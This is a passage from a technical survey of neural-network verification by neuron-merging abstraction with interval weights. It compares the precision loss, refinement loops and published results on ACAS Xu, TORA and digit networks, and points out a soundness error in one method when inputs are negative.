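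On random ReLU networks with two layers of 20 neurons, mixed monotonicity took 0.25 seconds on average and the symbolic method took 368 seconds. The symbolic method's ranges were also about 30% wider. With six layers, mixed monotonicity took about 4 seconds, but its ranges grew roughly tenfold with each additional layer. With ten layers of 100 neurons and SiLU activations, mixed monotonicity took 47 minutes. Meyer did not compare against plain box propagation, so the results don't show how much precision the extra computing time adds.

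### The four-neuron example under each method

The methods give the following ranges for the original four-neuron network and for two ways of merging it:

| Method | All four merged | Merged in equal pairs | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILP | −12 to 12 | −4 to 0 | −4 to 0 |
| Interval stars | −12 to 12 | −4 to 0 | −4 to 0 |
| Lower and upper networks | −4 to 12 | −4 to 0 | −4 to 0 |
| Box propagation | −12 to 12 | −6 to 2 | −6 to 2 |

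With all four neurons merged, box propagation computes [1, 3]·[0, 1] = [0, 3] for the hidden neuron and [−4, 4]·[0, 3] = [−12, 12] for the output. On the original network, it computes hidden intervals of [0, 1], [0, 1], [0, 3] and [0, 3]. The outgoing weights are 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the output interval is [0 + 0 − 3 − 3, 1 + 1 − 0 − 0] = [−6, 2]. Box propagation, the analysis that takes the least computation, is therefore more precise on the original network than an exact analysis of this abstraction.

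With equal pairs, the MILP encodes that both hidden values depend on the same x, and it finds the true range of −4 to 0. Box propagation treats the two values as independent and gives at best −6 to 2. When all four neurons are merged, the range from the lower and upper networks misses a third of the abstract network's range. It still contains the original's outputs, but its lower end of −4 is equal to the original's lowest output.

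## How much smaller the abstraction gets and how much precision it loses

Merging can shrink a network considerably, but in the published experiments the computed output ranges are extremely wide. When Lal and Prabhakar merged each 50-neuron layer of four ACAS Xu networks into eight neurons, their upper bounds on the clear-of-conflict score were between 10¹⁴ and 3 × 10¹⁵. The standard safety property requires a score of at most 1,500. The abstraction loses precision because positive and negative weights no longer cancel, the most extreme weight in a group is applied to the whole group, and the errors multiply from layer to layer.

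### Where the precision goes

Suppose 50 hidden neurons all have the value 1, and half have an outgoing weight of 1 and half have −1. The output is 25 − 25 = 0. Merging all 50 neurons into one gives an outgoing weight of 50·[−1, 1] = [−50, 50], so the abstract network can output anything from −50 to 50. Exact cancellation is unusual, but with random signs the original output would typically still be only about √50 ≈ 7 in magnitude.

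Grouping the neurons by the sign of their outgoing weight restores the exact result here, but only because all the hidden values are equal. If instead the input is 1 and the incoming weights in each group vary between 0 and 2, with an average of 1, the original output is still 0. The merged neurons have outgoing weights of exactly 25 and −25, but their values can each vary from 0 to 2 independently, so the output range is again −50 to 50.

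The abstraction also loses precision when all weights are positive, because the merging rule multiplies the group size by the smallest and largest weights instead of the average. If ten neurons with the value 1 have nine outgoing weights of 0.1 and one of 1, they contribute 1.9 in total. The merged edge has the weight interval [1, 10], so it can contribute up to 10. When the targets are merged too, a single outlier among the 100 weights between two groups of ten neurons sets the upper end for all of them.

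Each layer multiplies the errors of the layer before it. If merging makes the highest values in one layer five times too high, and the next layer adds another factor of five, the result is 25 times too high. After six such layers, it is 5⁶ = 15,625 times too high.

### How large the range can become

A simple bound limits this growth. Let V be the highest value that any abstract neuron in one hidden layer can take, and let W be the largest absolute value of the original weights from this layer to the next. An edge from a group A then has a weight of at most |A|·W, so it contributes at most |A|·W·V. The group sizes add up to n, the number of original neurons in the layer, so without biases a neuron in the next layer receives at most

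n·W·V.

ReLU cannot increase a positive sum, so this limit also applies to the next layer's values. Each further layer multiplies the limit by its own n·W. A bias adds at most its absolute value at each layer, and later layers multiply that amount too.

An ACAS Xu network has six layers of 50 neurons, and each of these layers feeds another layer. If the largest weight is 1, the output can therefore be up to 50⁶ (about 1.6 × 10¹⁰) times as large as the values in the first hidden layer. If the largest weight is 2, the factor is 100⁶ = 10¹².

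The same limit applies to the original network, so it doesn't by itself show that merging loses precision. But an abstract network can reach the limit when the original stays far below it. Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. A single path of weights equal to 1 leads from the input to the output, and all other weights and biases are 0. The original output is x, so it never exceeds 1. If we merge each hidden layer into one neuron, the first edge has the weight interval [0, 1], and each of the six later edges has the interval [0, 50]. The highest abstract output is then 50⁶. Merging neurons in groups of five instead would reduce it to 5⁶ = 15,625, and groups of two would reduce it to 2⁶ = 64.

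Box propagation through an ordinary network also produces growing intervals. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) shows that each layer multiplies interval widths by the absolute values of its weights, and that ReLU cannot increase them. Pruning sets some weights to 0, so it tends to narrow the intervals, and in the paper's experiments this trend persisted after retraining. Merging doesn't have this benefit, because it replaces every weight in a group with an interval that runs from the group's smallest weight to its largest.

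### Losing precision when an exact merge exists

The interval rule can lose precision even when two neurons are identical and an ordinary network could merge them exactly. In the example from *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, one neuron with an outgoing weight of 4 can replace two identical neurons with outgoing weights of 1 and 3, but the interval rule gives the weight interval [2, 6]. The rule computes each interval from only the weights between two layers, so it does not use the incoming weights that make the neurons identical.

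A network with six hidden layers of two neurons each shows how the errors accumulate when this structure repeats. Both neurons in the first hidden layer have the value x, and every later neuron, including the output, has incoming weights of 1 and 3. The two neurons in each layer therefore have equal values, and the output is 4⁶·x = 4,096x. After merging each pair, the output for a positive x ranges from 2⁶·x = 64x to 6⁶·x = 46,656x. The upper bound is more than 11 times the true output, although all weights are positive and every merge could have been exact.

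### Random partitions of an ACAS Xu network

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal report results for one ACAS Xu network and mention similar behavior on several others. They built abstractions with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 abstract neurons, presumably per hidden layer, since six layers need at least six neurons. That would give the abstract networks 12 to 192 hidden ReLUs, compared with 300 in the original. For each size, they tried 30 random partitions and recorded the average, lowest and highest computing times and output bounds.

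The upper bound fell steeply over the first few sizes and also varied between partitions of the same size. With two abstract neurons, the highest bound was about twice the lowest, so a better partition can improve precision without making the network larger. The lower bound was 0 in every run, which is not very informative because the encoding never gives a negative bound.

Gurobi did not finish on the unmerged network, so Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal had no exact range for comparison. Their results show that larger abstractions are more precise, but not how close any of them comes to the original. Katz and colleagues had already proved the limit of 1,500 for 41 of the 45 networks, which provided a reference point. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal don't state which inputs they used. If some were negative, the error in their encoding may have affected the bounds.

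### Upper bounds of 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵

Lal and Prabhakar give numbers for four ACAS Xu networks, which they call N1 to N4. They started with a coarse abstraction and refined it twice, using groups of about eight, four and two neurons. The table lists the computing times and the upper bounds on the clear-of-conflict score.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Hidden ReLUs | Time | N1 | N2 | N3 | N4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
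| 8 | 48 | 1.2 s | 2.97 × 10¹⁵ | 2.87 × 10¹⁴ | 1.09 × 10¹⁵ | 1.49 × 10¹⁴ |
| 13 | 78 | 2.0 s | 7.67 × 10¹³ | 1.03 × 10¹³ | 4.19 × 10¹³ | 4.62 × 10¹² |
| 25 | 150 | 3.7–5.6 s | 3.26 × 10¹¹ | 1.54 × 10¹¹ | 2.99 × 10¹¹ | 3.92 × 10¹⁰ |

They checked whether the score stays below 10¹². The abstractions with 8 and 13 neurons per layer were too coarse to verify this on any of the four networks, but those with 25, half as many as in the original networks, were sufficient.

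A limit of 10¹² has no practical meaning for this score, because it is about 670 million times the limit of 1,500 in the standard property that Katz and colleagues checked. Even the lowest bound in the table, 3.92 × 10¹⁰, is 26 million times that limit, so none of these abstractions comes close to proving that property.

Lal and Prabhakar give no times for the unmerged ACAS Xu networks, so the table doesn't show whether merging saved any time. By 2026, the verifier α,β-CROWN was solving standard ACAS Xu instances on the unmerged networks in under two seconds each, though on different hardware.

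### Errors that feed back into the controller

The TORA experiment does include the original network. Lal and Prabhakar reduced each of the controller's 100-neuron hidden layers to 7 or 13 neurons. The ranges are for the fourth state variable, and the times are averages for one pass through the control loop.

| Steps | Original: time | Original: range | 7 neurons: time | 7 neurons: range | 13 neurons: time | 13 neurons: range |
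|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.73 s | 2.64 to 2.84 | 0.11 s | 6.0 to 3.11 × 10⁷ | 0.23 s | 5.0 to 6.8 × 10⁶ |
| 4 | 19.67 s | 3.25 to 3.38 | 0.47 s | 0 to 2.28 × 10¹⁴ | 2.21 s | 0 to 1.06 × 10¹³ |
| 6 | 16.86 s | 2.80 to 2.94 | 0.96 s | 0 to 1.67 × 10²¹ | 3.42 s | 0 to 1.66 × 10¹⁹ |
| 8 | 14.29 s | 2.84 to 3.64 | 1.46 s | 0 to 7.79 × 10²⁰ | 4.20 s | 0 to 1.23 × 10¹⁸ |

The paper prints the original range for eight steps with the larger number first, so one of its ends may be a misprint.

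At two steps, the smaller abstraction was about 125 times as fast as the original, but its range was roughly 155 million times as wide. The speed advantage shrinks with more steps. At eight steps, the abstraction with seven neurons per layer was about 10 times as fast as the original, and the one with 13 was 3.4 times as fast. Lal and Prabhakar attribute the rising times to ReLUs splitting the reachable set into more and more pieces.

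The ranges grow so quickly because the controller's output becomes part of its input at a later step, so running the loop several times has much the same effect as adding layers to the network. With seven neurons per layer, the upper bound grew by a factor of about 7.3 million from two to four steps and again from four to six. With 13 neurons, both factors were about 1.6 million. From six to eight steps, however, both upper bounds fell, and Lal and Prabhakar don't explain why.

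Gains in precision also multiply from step to step. Using 13 neurons instead of 7 lowered the upper bound by a factor of 4.6 at two steps, 21 at four and 101 at six. But the resulting range was still too wide to be useful for a variable that stays near 3.

### Why the true ranges are probably even wider

The abstraction is less precise than these results suggest, because Lal and Prabhakar computed their ranges from only the lower and upper networks, two of the many instantiations that Sotoudeh and Thakur's definition covers.

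If a verifier computes the output sets of both networks exactly, the abstract network can produce every output it finds. For a single output neuron, the abstract network can also produce every value between those outputs, because its weights can vary continuously from their lower to their upper bounds. The abstract network's true range therefore contains the computed range and may be much wider. The same is true of the state ranges in TORA, since a wider range of controller outputs can only widen the range of states at the next step. This argument requires exact output sets, because a verifier that overestimates them could also make the computed ranges too wide.

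The ACAS Xu upper bounds are probably least affected for the smallest networks. The upper network gives the true maximum if, after the first layer, no weight interval has a negative upper end. With groups of eight, an edge between two hidden groups covers 64 weights, and its interval has a negative upper end only if all 64 are negative.

With groups of two, an edge between hidden groups covers only four weights. If the signs were random, all four would be negative for one edge in 16, giving that edge a negative upper end. The same would be true of one in four edges to an output neuron. Such an edge contributes most when its source neuron has its lowest possible value, but the upper network uses the highest, so the computed maximum can be too low.

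This may partly explain why the bounds fell by factors of 67 to 235 between 13 and 25 neurons per layer, but only by factors of 26 to 39 between 8 and 13. It also means the method is probably least reliable at 25 neurons, the only size for which it returned "safe".

Lower bounds can be far off even in coarse abstractions, as in the four-neuron example, where the method gives −4 instead of −12.

### The reviewers' objections and later comparisons

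The NeurIPS reviewers of Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's paper liked the idea but thought the evidence was weak. One objected that the paper had only one experiment, on a "rather toy" network, and no comparison with other methods, which made it impossible to judge how useful the method was. Another asked for a measure of over-approximation that would allow comparison with earlier work. The third asked how many more false alarms the method would cause and how well it would handle networks of realistic size.

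Manino and colleagues provide the most direct answer on baselines and scale. They tested the interval rule on an ACAS Xu network and three larger ones:

- a network for recognizing handwritten digits, with six layers of 256 neurons;
- an audio network for detecting faults in machines, with eight layers of 128 neurons and one of eight;
- the last 16 layers of a network that detects people in images, with up to 4,608 neurons per layer.

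Manino and colleagues compared the interval-weight method with their own method, the merging method from *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, and FastLin, which computes linear bounds that hold only near a chosen input. Where possible, the three merging methods produced networks with the same number of neurons per layer. For each network, the researchers picked an input, sampled 10,000 points at a fixed distance from it, and measured how far the computed bounds were from the original network's output at each point. They reported the largest error.

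The original network has only one output for each point, so all of this error comes from the abstraction. Both earlier merging methods had extremely large errors, and the new method was several orders of magnitude more precise. But the order in which the program merged the neurons may have made the interval rule look less precise than it is.

The interval rule was the fastest of the three merging methods at building an abstraction. However, computing the bounds for one input took longer than running the original network:

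| Network | Original | Interval abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 0.10 ms | 0.76 ms |
| Handwritten digits | 4.8 ms | 67 ms |
| Machine sounds | 5.5 ms | 59 ms |
| People in images | 12.5 ms | 246 ms |

Most of these times varied by about as much as their averages, and Manino and colleagues had not optimized their code for this step. The slowdown shows that fewer neurons don't guarantee faster computation, but it matters little for verification, where solving the query takes far longer than evaluating single inputs.

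None of this evidence settles the question about false alarms, though Lal and Prabhakar's ACAS Xu results come closest. With 8 or 13 neurons per layer, all eight attempts to prove the limit of 10¹² failed. If both papers used the same inputs, at least some of these failures must be false alarms, because Katz and colleagues had proved a far stricter limit for most ACAS Xu networks.

Other papers compare verification with and without merging, but they don't use interval weights. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* reports that merging improved the performance of the verifier Marabou. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) reports that its method cut the verification time of two exact verifiers by up to 86.3% and 78.0%, and was 11.6 to 26.6 times as fast as the most similar earlier method. These results show that abstraction can save time, but not that the interval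 rule is precise enough to do so.

*Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (2023) compares other merging methods at equal reduction rates. When the methods used only the weights, representing each group by one neuron worked better for small reductions, and linear combinations of neurons worked better for large ones. The paper also compares abstractions based on weights, which can provide guarantees for every input, with those based on data, which rely on later inputs being similar to that data.

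Lal and Prabhakar's 2023 results appear to be the latest measurements for merged networks with interval weights. Newer work on merging, such as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* and *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, both from 2025, keeps the remaining neurons' weights exact. It removes the merged neurons and adds to the next layer's biases an interval for their combined contribution. The loss of precision then depends on how much the removed neurons' values can vary over one set of inputs, so merging neurons with opposite outgoing weights causes little loss if their values hardly change.

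## Choosing which neurons to merge and refining a result that is too loose

If an abstract network is too loose to prove a property, a verifier can split some of the groups of merged neurons and try again. For ReLU networks, splitting a group never adds behaviors, and repeated splitting must eventually give an answer, at worst by returning to the original network. How soon the verifier gets an answer depends mostly on which neurons share a group.

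### The refinement loop

The loop has four steps:

1. Choose a partition of the hidden layers and build the abstract network.
2. Check whether the abstract network can produce a forbidden output for any allowed input. If it can't, the original network is safe, and the loop stops.
3. Otherwise, take the input from the violation that the solver found and run the original network on it. If the output is forbidden, the violation is real, and the loop stops.
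4. If the output is allowed, the counterexample is spurious. Split at least one group, recompute the intervals from the original weights, and return to step 2.

When the spurious counterexample also determines which group to split, the method is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR). Researchers have used it in other areas of formal verification since 2000.

A proof of safety needs only the last abstract network, so a program can discard the earlier ones. The sample proof in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, for example, shows step by step that the last abstract network contains the original, and that a "safe" verdict therefore carries over to the original.

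One split may not be enough to rule out the reported input. If all weights are single numbers, a program can test this by running the refined network once on that input. With interval weights, Marzari and colleagues' hardness result applies even to this test. Box propagation on the reported input is a partial substitute that takes little compute. If the resulting interval contains no forbidden output, the split has removed the false alarm. Otherwise, the program can split further or repeat the full query.

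### Why splitting never adds behaviors

Suppose that a refinement splits a group A into smaller groups A₁, …, Aₘ. For any run of the finer network, give A the average of the values of its parts, weighted by their sizes:

v(A) = ( |A₁|·v(A₁) + … + |Aₘ|·v(Aₘ) ) / |A|.

In the finer network, the edge from Aᵢ to a target has weight |Aᵢ|·wᵢ, where wᵢ lies in the hull of the original weights on that edge. The parts together contribute Σᵢ |Aᵢ|·wᵢ·v(Aᵢ). The merged neuron contributes the same amount if its weight is |A|·w, where w is the average of the wᵢ, weighted by |Aᵢ|·v(Aᵢ). ReLU values are never negative, so w lies between the smallest and largest wᵢ, and therefore in the hull for the whole group A. If v(A) is 0, all the v(Aᵢ) are 0 and any weight works.

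If the refinement also splits a target group B, the coarser network must give B the average of its parts' values. This average lies between the smallest and largest values, so some mixture of the weights and biases of the two extreme parts produces it, as in the soundness proof. The mixture stays inside the hull for B. Repeating this layer by layer from the unmerged inputs to the unmerged outputs gives a run of the coarser network with the same input and output.

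The proof requires non-negative hidden values. In the Leaky ReLU example, refinement adds a behavior because splitting the merged network's only group restores the original network, which can output (0.5, 1, −0.5), while the merged network can't.

The proof also assumes that the program computes each abstract network directly from its partition or uses Lal and Prabhakar's annotations. Under the original rule, merging neurons one at a time can give a narrower interval than merging them all at once, and recomputing that interval during a later refinement would widen it.

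### Why the loop ends

Every round adds at least one abstract neuron, and the abstract network can't have more neurons than the original. If an ACAS Xu abstraction starts with one group per hidden layer, the loop can make at most 294 splits before all 300 hidden neurons are separate. Every interval then contains a single number and the abstract network is identical to the original, so any violation found in it is also a violation in the original.

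This guarantee assumes the solver is exact and finishes on every network in the sequence, including the original if the loop reaches it. Gurobi did not finish on the unmerged ACAS Xu network that Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal tested, so the loop could have stalled there.

With an inexact analysis, the loop can end without an answer. Suppose the output of the four-neuron network must be at most 1. Box propagation gives an upper bound of 2 for the original network, and merging can't lower that bound, so no partition leads to a proof. Box propagation also doesn't supply a violating input for step 3.

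### Good and bad splits of the same group

The four neurons have incoming weights 1, 1, 3 and 3 and outgoing weights 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the input x lies between 0 and 1. With all four in one group, the abstract output can reach 12. An exact solver may report this output as a violation at x = 1, but the original network outputs −4 there, so the violation is false and the group has to be split.

Numbering the neurons 1 to 4 in the order listed, the possible splits give these exact output ranges:

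| Groups | Hidden neurons | Output range | Proves "at most 1"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 1 | −12 to 12 | no |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 2 | −12 to 12 | no |
| {1} and {2, 3, 4} | 2 | −8 to 10 | no |
| {3} and {1, 2, 4} | 2 | −12 to 6 | no |
| {1}, {3} and {2, 4} | 3 | −8 to 4 | no |
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 2 | −4 to 0 | yes |

Grouping neurons with equal weights gives the exact range of the original. Pairing one neuron of each kind doubles the size of the abstract network without narrowing the range, because each merged neuron has the incoming interval [1, 3] and the outgoing interval [−2, 2] and so can contribute up to 6 in either direction. Even three hidden neurons give a wider range than two well-chosen ones if one group still mixes the two kinds.

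There are only three ways to divide four neurons into two pairs, so a random choice finds the exact one a third of the time. In a layer with 25 neurons of each kind, there are about 6.3 × 10¹³ ways to divide them into two groups of 25, and only one of them separates the kinds.

### What a splitting rule should measure

The solver's violation contains more than an input. It also assigns a value m to the merged neuron and a weight |A|·u to its outgoing edge, where u lies in the hull of the original weights. On the same input, original neuron i has some value vᵢ and outgoing weight wᵢ. The error in the group's contribution is

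|A|·u·m − Σᵢ wᵢ·vᵢ = Σᵢ (u·m − wᵢ·vᵢ),

so neuron i accounts for u·m − wᵢ·vᵢ of it.

For the violation at x = 1, m is 3 and u is 1. Neurons 1 and 2 each account for 3 − 1 = 2, and neurons 3 and 4 each account for 3 + 3 = 6. These shares add up to 16, the difference between the true output of −4 and the abstract output of 12. If the remaining neurons still have the same extreme weights, separating a single neuron lowers the upper bound by that neuron's share, to 10 for neuron 1 and to 6 for neuron 3. Splitting the group where the shares jump from 2 to 6 gives the exact partition in one step.

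Each share has two parts:

u·m − wᵢ·vᵢ = (u − wᵢ)·m + wᵢ·(m − vᵢ).

The first part comes from differences between outgoing weights, and the second from differences between the neurons' values. In the example, differences between outgoing weights cause 12 of the 16 units of error, so a rule that compares only incoming weights or values would miss most of the error.

The best split also depends on the property. For a lower bound, separating neuron 1 raises the minimum from −12 to −8, while separating neuron 3 doesn't change it.

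In a deeper network, later layers may amplify an error or nearly cancel it, so a rule also has to estimate how strongly each neuron affects the output. *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* does this for abstractions that replace neurons with linear combinations of others. One of its rules compares a neuron's value in the original network with the value of its replacement. Another also uses the gradient, which measures how much a small change in that neuron would change the output. Both rules choose from all the replaced neurons instead of undoing the latest replacement, so they can account for the combined effect of all replacements.

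### Random groups and uniform halving

The experiments with the interval rule used much simpler ways of choosing which neurons to merge. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal tried 30 random partitions for each size, a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so the best partition may be far better than any they tried.

Lal and Prabhakar roughly halved every group at each refinement, including groups that caused no error, and did not use counterexamples. Halving needs only a few rounds. They don't say which neurons they merged.

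They suggest counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) as future work, but nobody appears to have published a CEGAR loop for INNs since. Other work uses counterexamples differently. For example, *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses them to decide how to divide a verification problem into cases, and doesn't merge neurons.

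### Sorting neurons by their effect on the output

In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz built a complete refinement loop for abstractions with single-number weights. Their abstract network has one output, which is meant to be at least as high as the original network's output for every input. So if the abstract output never exceeds a limit, the original output doesn't either.

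A few extra neurons can turn more complex properties into this form. Suppose a property forbids the second output from exceeding the first or the third. The neurons ReLU(y₂ − y₁) and ReLU(y₂ − y₃) are both 0 exactly when the property holds, so it is enough to prove that their sum never exceeds 0.

The method first sorts the hidden neurons by their effect on the output. If increasing a neuron's value can raise the output through some edges and lower it through others, the method replaces the neuron with copies that have the same incoming edges and divides the outgoing edges among them, so that each copy only raises or only lowers the output. It also separates positive outgoing weights from negative ones. A neuron can need up to four copies, so an ACAS Xu network can grow from 300 hidden neurons to 1,200 before any merging.

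The program may merge only neurons of the same type. The merged neuron gets

- the largest of the original incoming weights if its type raises the output, or the smallest if its type lowers the output;
- the sum of the original outgoing weights.

In the four-neuron example, neurons 1 and 2 raise the output and neurons 3 and 4 lower it. Merging each pair gives incoming weights of 1 and 3 and outgoing weights of 2 and −2, so the output is again exactly −4x. The sorting rules out the bad pairings, and the coarsest permitted abstraction proves the property without refinement. Because every weight is a single number, an ordinary verifier can analyse the merged network. However, this network gives only an upper bound, so a lower bound requires a second abstraction.

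### Negative inputs break the guarantee

Elboher and colleagues state that the abstract output is at least as high as the original for every input. This is false for merges in the first hidden layer if inputs can be negative. Suppose a network has one input x and two ReLU neurons with incoming weights −1 and −3 and outgoing weights of 1. Both neurons raise the output, so the merged neuron gets the larger incoming weight, −1, and the sum of the outgoing weights, 2. At x = −1, the original output is 1 + 3 = 4, but the abstract output is 2. A verifier could then wrongly conclude that the original output never exceeds 3.

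The reason is the same as in the MILP encoding: a larger weight gives a larger product only if the source value isn't negative. When explaining one merge, Elboher and colleagues mention that the source values come from ReLUs, which is true in later layers but not in the first. Measuring every input from its lower limit and adjusting the biases before merging would fix this. Some ACAS Xu inputs, such as the angles, can be negative, and the paper doesn't mention a correction. If the program doesn't make one, some of its "safe" verdicts may be wrong.

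### Splitting guided by a counterexample

Elboher and colleagues choose which neuron to split from its group by running the original and abstract networks on the spurious counterexample. For each incoming edge of each original neuron, they multiply the amount that merging changed the edge's weight by the difference between the merged and original neurons' values. They then remove the neuron with the highest product from its group.

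In the example, three neurons have the values 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron has the value 4. The neurons' highest products are 9, 0 and 4, so the rule separates the first neuron from the merged one. But the rule ignores outgoing weights. If these were 1, 7 and 4, separating the first neuron would lower the output by 1·3 = 3, while separating the third would lower it by 4·2 = 8.

The omission would matter more for an INN. In this method, merging adds up the outgoing weights, so it loses precision only through the incoming ones. INN merging takes a hull of both the incoming and the outgoing weights. For the four-neuron INN at x = 1, with 3 as the merged weight and value, the refinement rule scores neurons 1 and 2 at 2·2 = 4 and neurons 3 and 4 at 0. It would therefore separate neuron 1, which leaves an upper bound of 10, although separating neuron 3 would give 6.

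Elboher and colleagues compared their loop with the verifier Marabou alone, using a limit of 20 hours per query:

| ACAS Xu queries | Solved by Marabou alone | Solved with abstraction | Median time, Marabou alone | Median time, with abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 queries on two properties | 35 | 58 | 63,671 s | 1,045 s |
| 900 robustness queries | 893 | 805 | 15.07 s | 0.026 s |

The medians cover only queries that both versions solved. A robustness query tests whether a small change to an input can change the network's advisory. Abstraction made most of these queries much faster, but the version that used it solved 88 fewer of them.

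The loop also didn't always end with a small network. On the 90 queries, the abstract networks that were enough to settle a query averaged 385 neurons, more than the original's 310 (including inputs and outputs). For the robustness queries, the average was 104.

They also tested how far to merge at the start. One strategy merges everything it can, leaving at most four neurons per hidden layer. The other repeatedly merges the pair with the most similar incoming weights and stops when a sampled input violates the property. They expected stopping early to be faster, but merging everything almost always was. *Abstraction and Refinement* later found the opposite on ACAS Xu robustness queries. With the smallest perturbation tested, stopping early took 629 seconds on average and merging everything took 1,373.

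### When the order of merging limits refinement

*Abstraction and Refinement* improves on this method with a tool called NARv. NARv needs at most two copies of each neuron because it no longer separates outgoing weights by sign. It can also replace a neuron with a constant equal to the neuron's upper or lower bound for the inputs in the query. This is often more precise than merging two neurons with very different weights.

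The paper also shows that when merging uses maximums and sums, the result depends on which layer the program merges first. Suppose neurons a and b feed neurons c and d, all of which raise the output. The weights from a to c and from b to d are 1, and the other two are 0. Merging a with b first gives weights of 1 to both c and d, and merging c with d then leaves a weight of 1. Merging c with d first gives weights of 1 from both a and b, which add up to 2 when a and b merge.

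Undoing merges in an arbitrary order could make the abstraction unsound, so NARv records which merges depend on which others and undoes a merge only if no remaining merge depends on it. An INN computed directly from its partition doesn't have this restriction, because the smallest and largest weights between two groups don't depend on the order in which neurons were merged. A refinement loop for INNs could therefore split any group at any time.

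### Merging neurons by similarity

*Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), presented at the conference IJCAI, uses the same two types of neurons and the same maximum and minimum rules. Its tool, ARVerifier, measures the similarity of two neurons by

- how much the intervals of their possible values overlap, as a fraction of the combined interval;
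- how much their values differ on a set of test inputs;
- how much their incoming weights differ.

It also favors merges in later layers, because errors made in earlier layers have more layers to grow through. Merging stops when a test input violates the property. ARVerifier takes these inputs from an adversarial attack, which changes an input step by step toward a violation. They come closer to violating the property than random inputs do, and they led to faster verification in most of the paper's tests.

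For refinement, the tool scores each merged neuron using the spurious counterexample. The score combines the values of the previous layer with the changes that restoring the neuron would make to its incoming and outgoing weights. It favors earlier layers. The score would be a better starting point for INNs than Elboher and colleagues' rule, whose main omission is the outgoing weights. The merging rule still needs the correction for negative inputs.

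Liu, Dong and colleagues tested ARVerifier with three verifiers on 186 ACAS Xu problems and on networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer that recognize handwritten digits. Total time fell by 11.6% with α,β-CROWN, which solved 323 problems instead of 316; by 18.7% with Verinet, which solved 315 instead of 302; and by 12.2% with Marabou, which solved 288 instead of 272.

They also report improvements of 26.64% over NARv and 46.87% over the method of Elboher and colleagues, but these percentages aren't comparable because they are calculated differently. ARVerifier took 51,445 seconds in total, NARv took 65,152 and the older method took 96,826. The first percentage is how much longer NARv took than ARVerifier, while the second is how much less time ARVerifier took than the older method. Calculated the second way, the improvement over NARv is 21%.

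### When refinement costs more than solving the original

The average times per problem, in seconds, show where ARVerifier saves time. The number after each layer count is the size of the allowed change to each pixel.

| Network | α,β-CROWN alone | With ARVerifier | Verinet alone | With ARVerifier | Marabou alone | With ARVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.9 | 9.5 | 6.2 | 10.8 | 147 | 126 |
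| Digits, 2 layers, 0.02 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 0.15 | 3.2 | 35 | 59 |
| Digits, 2 layers, 0.05 | 0.31 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 5.7 | 720 | 523 |
| Digits, 4 layers, 0.02 | 1.3 | 5.4 | 76 | 50 | 279 | 241 |
| Digits, 4 layers, 0.05 | 497 | 421 | 1,024 | 896 | 1,435 | 1,310 |
| Digits, 6 layers, 0.02 | 77 | 52 | 290 | 176 | 997 | 884 |
| Digits, 6 layers, 0.05 | 941 | 838 | 1,094 | 845 | 1,594 | 1,454 |

Abstraction slowed α,β-CROWN on four of the seven sets, Verinet on three and Marabou on one. It generally helped when the verifier alone needed more than about a minute. NARv shows the same pattern. On a two-layer digit network with a perturbation of 0.02, Marabou took 60 seconds alone and 100 with NARv. With a perturbation of 0.05, Marabou took 28,465 seconds alone and solved 7 of 25 problems, while with NARv it took 8,057 seconds and solved 20.

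The total time of a refinement loop depends on how quickly solving time grows with the number of neurons. Suppose a loop starts with six hidden neurons and has to add one per round until it reaches the original 300. If each added neuron doubles the solving time, the whole loop takes less than twice as long as solving the original directly. If the time grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, the loop takes about 150 times as long. Splitting many groups at once reduces the number of rounds, but may enlarge the network more than necessary.

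*Abstraction and Refinement* suggests that trying a fast, inexact analysis on the original network first would avoid much of the time wasted on easy problems. If the property is false, refinement can't produce a proof, and an adversarial attack on the original network may find a real violation much sooner.

For INNs, uniform halving would probably have taken longer than solving the original network directly on the standard ACAS Xu property. Even with groups of two neurons, Lal and Prabhakar's upper bounds were far too high to prove the property. Halving the groups again leaves every neuron on its own, so the loop would have had to solve the original network anyway, after three unsuccessful queries.

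## Constructions that lose less precision

Much of the looseness comes from the merging rule, which takes the hull of the outgoing weights and multiplies it by the group size. Several later constructions avoid this step. GINNACER keeps the outgoing weights exact and merges only the ReLUs, so its bounds are exact at one chosen input. Interval-bias reduction keeps single-number weights and puts all the error into the biases, but each reduced network is valid for only one set of inputs. Other successors keep interval weights and extend the approach to activation functions such as tanh.

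### Exact at one input, sound for every input

In GINNACER (Global Interval Neural Network Abstractions with Center-Exact Reconstruction), a method by Manino and colleagues, the user chooses one input as the center. The abstraction returns exactly the original network's output at the center, and an interval containing the original output for any other input.

The method uses the identity ReLU(z) = ReLU(−z) + z. It first runs the original network on the center and records which neurons are active. It then writes the value of each neuron i, whose sum is zᵢ, as ReLU(rᵢ) + tᵢ, where

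- rᵢ = zᵢ and tᵢ = 0 if the neuron is inactive at the center;
- rᵢ = −zᵢ and tᵢ = zᵢ if the neuron is active at the center.

Both forms equal ReLU(zᵢ) for every input. At the center, rᵢ is never positive, so ReLU(rᵢ) is 0 and only the linear part tᵢ remains.

To merge a group D, the method takes the largest weight on each incoming edge, and the largest bias, among the formulas for the group's rᵢ. These define a single sum r_D. If the source values aren't negative, r_D is at least as large as every rᵢ in the group, and therefore

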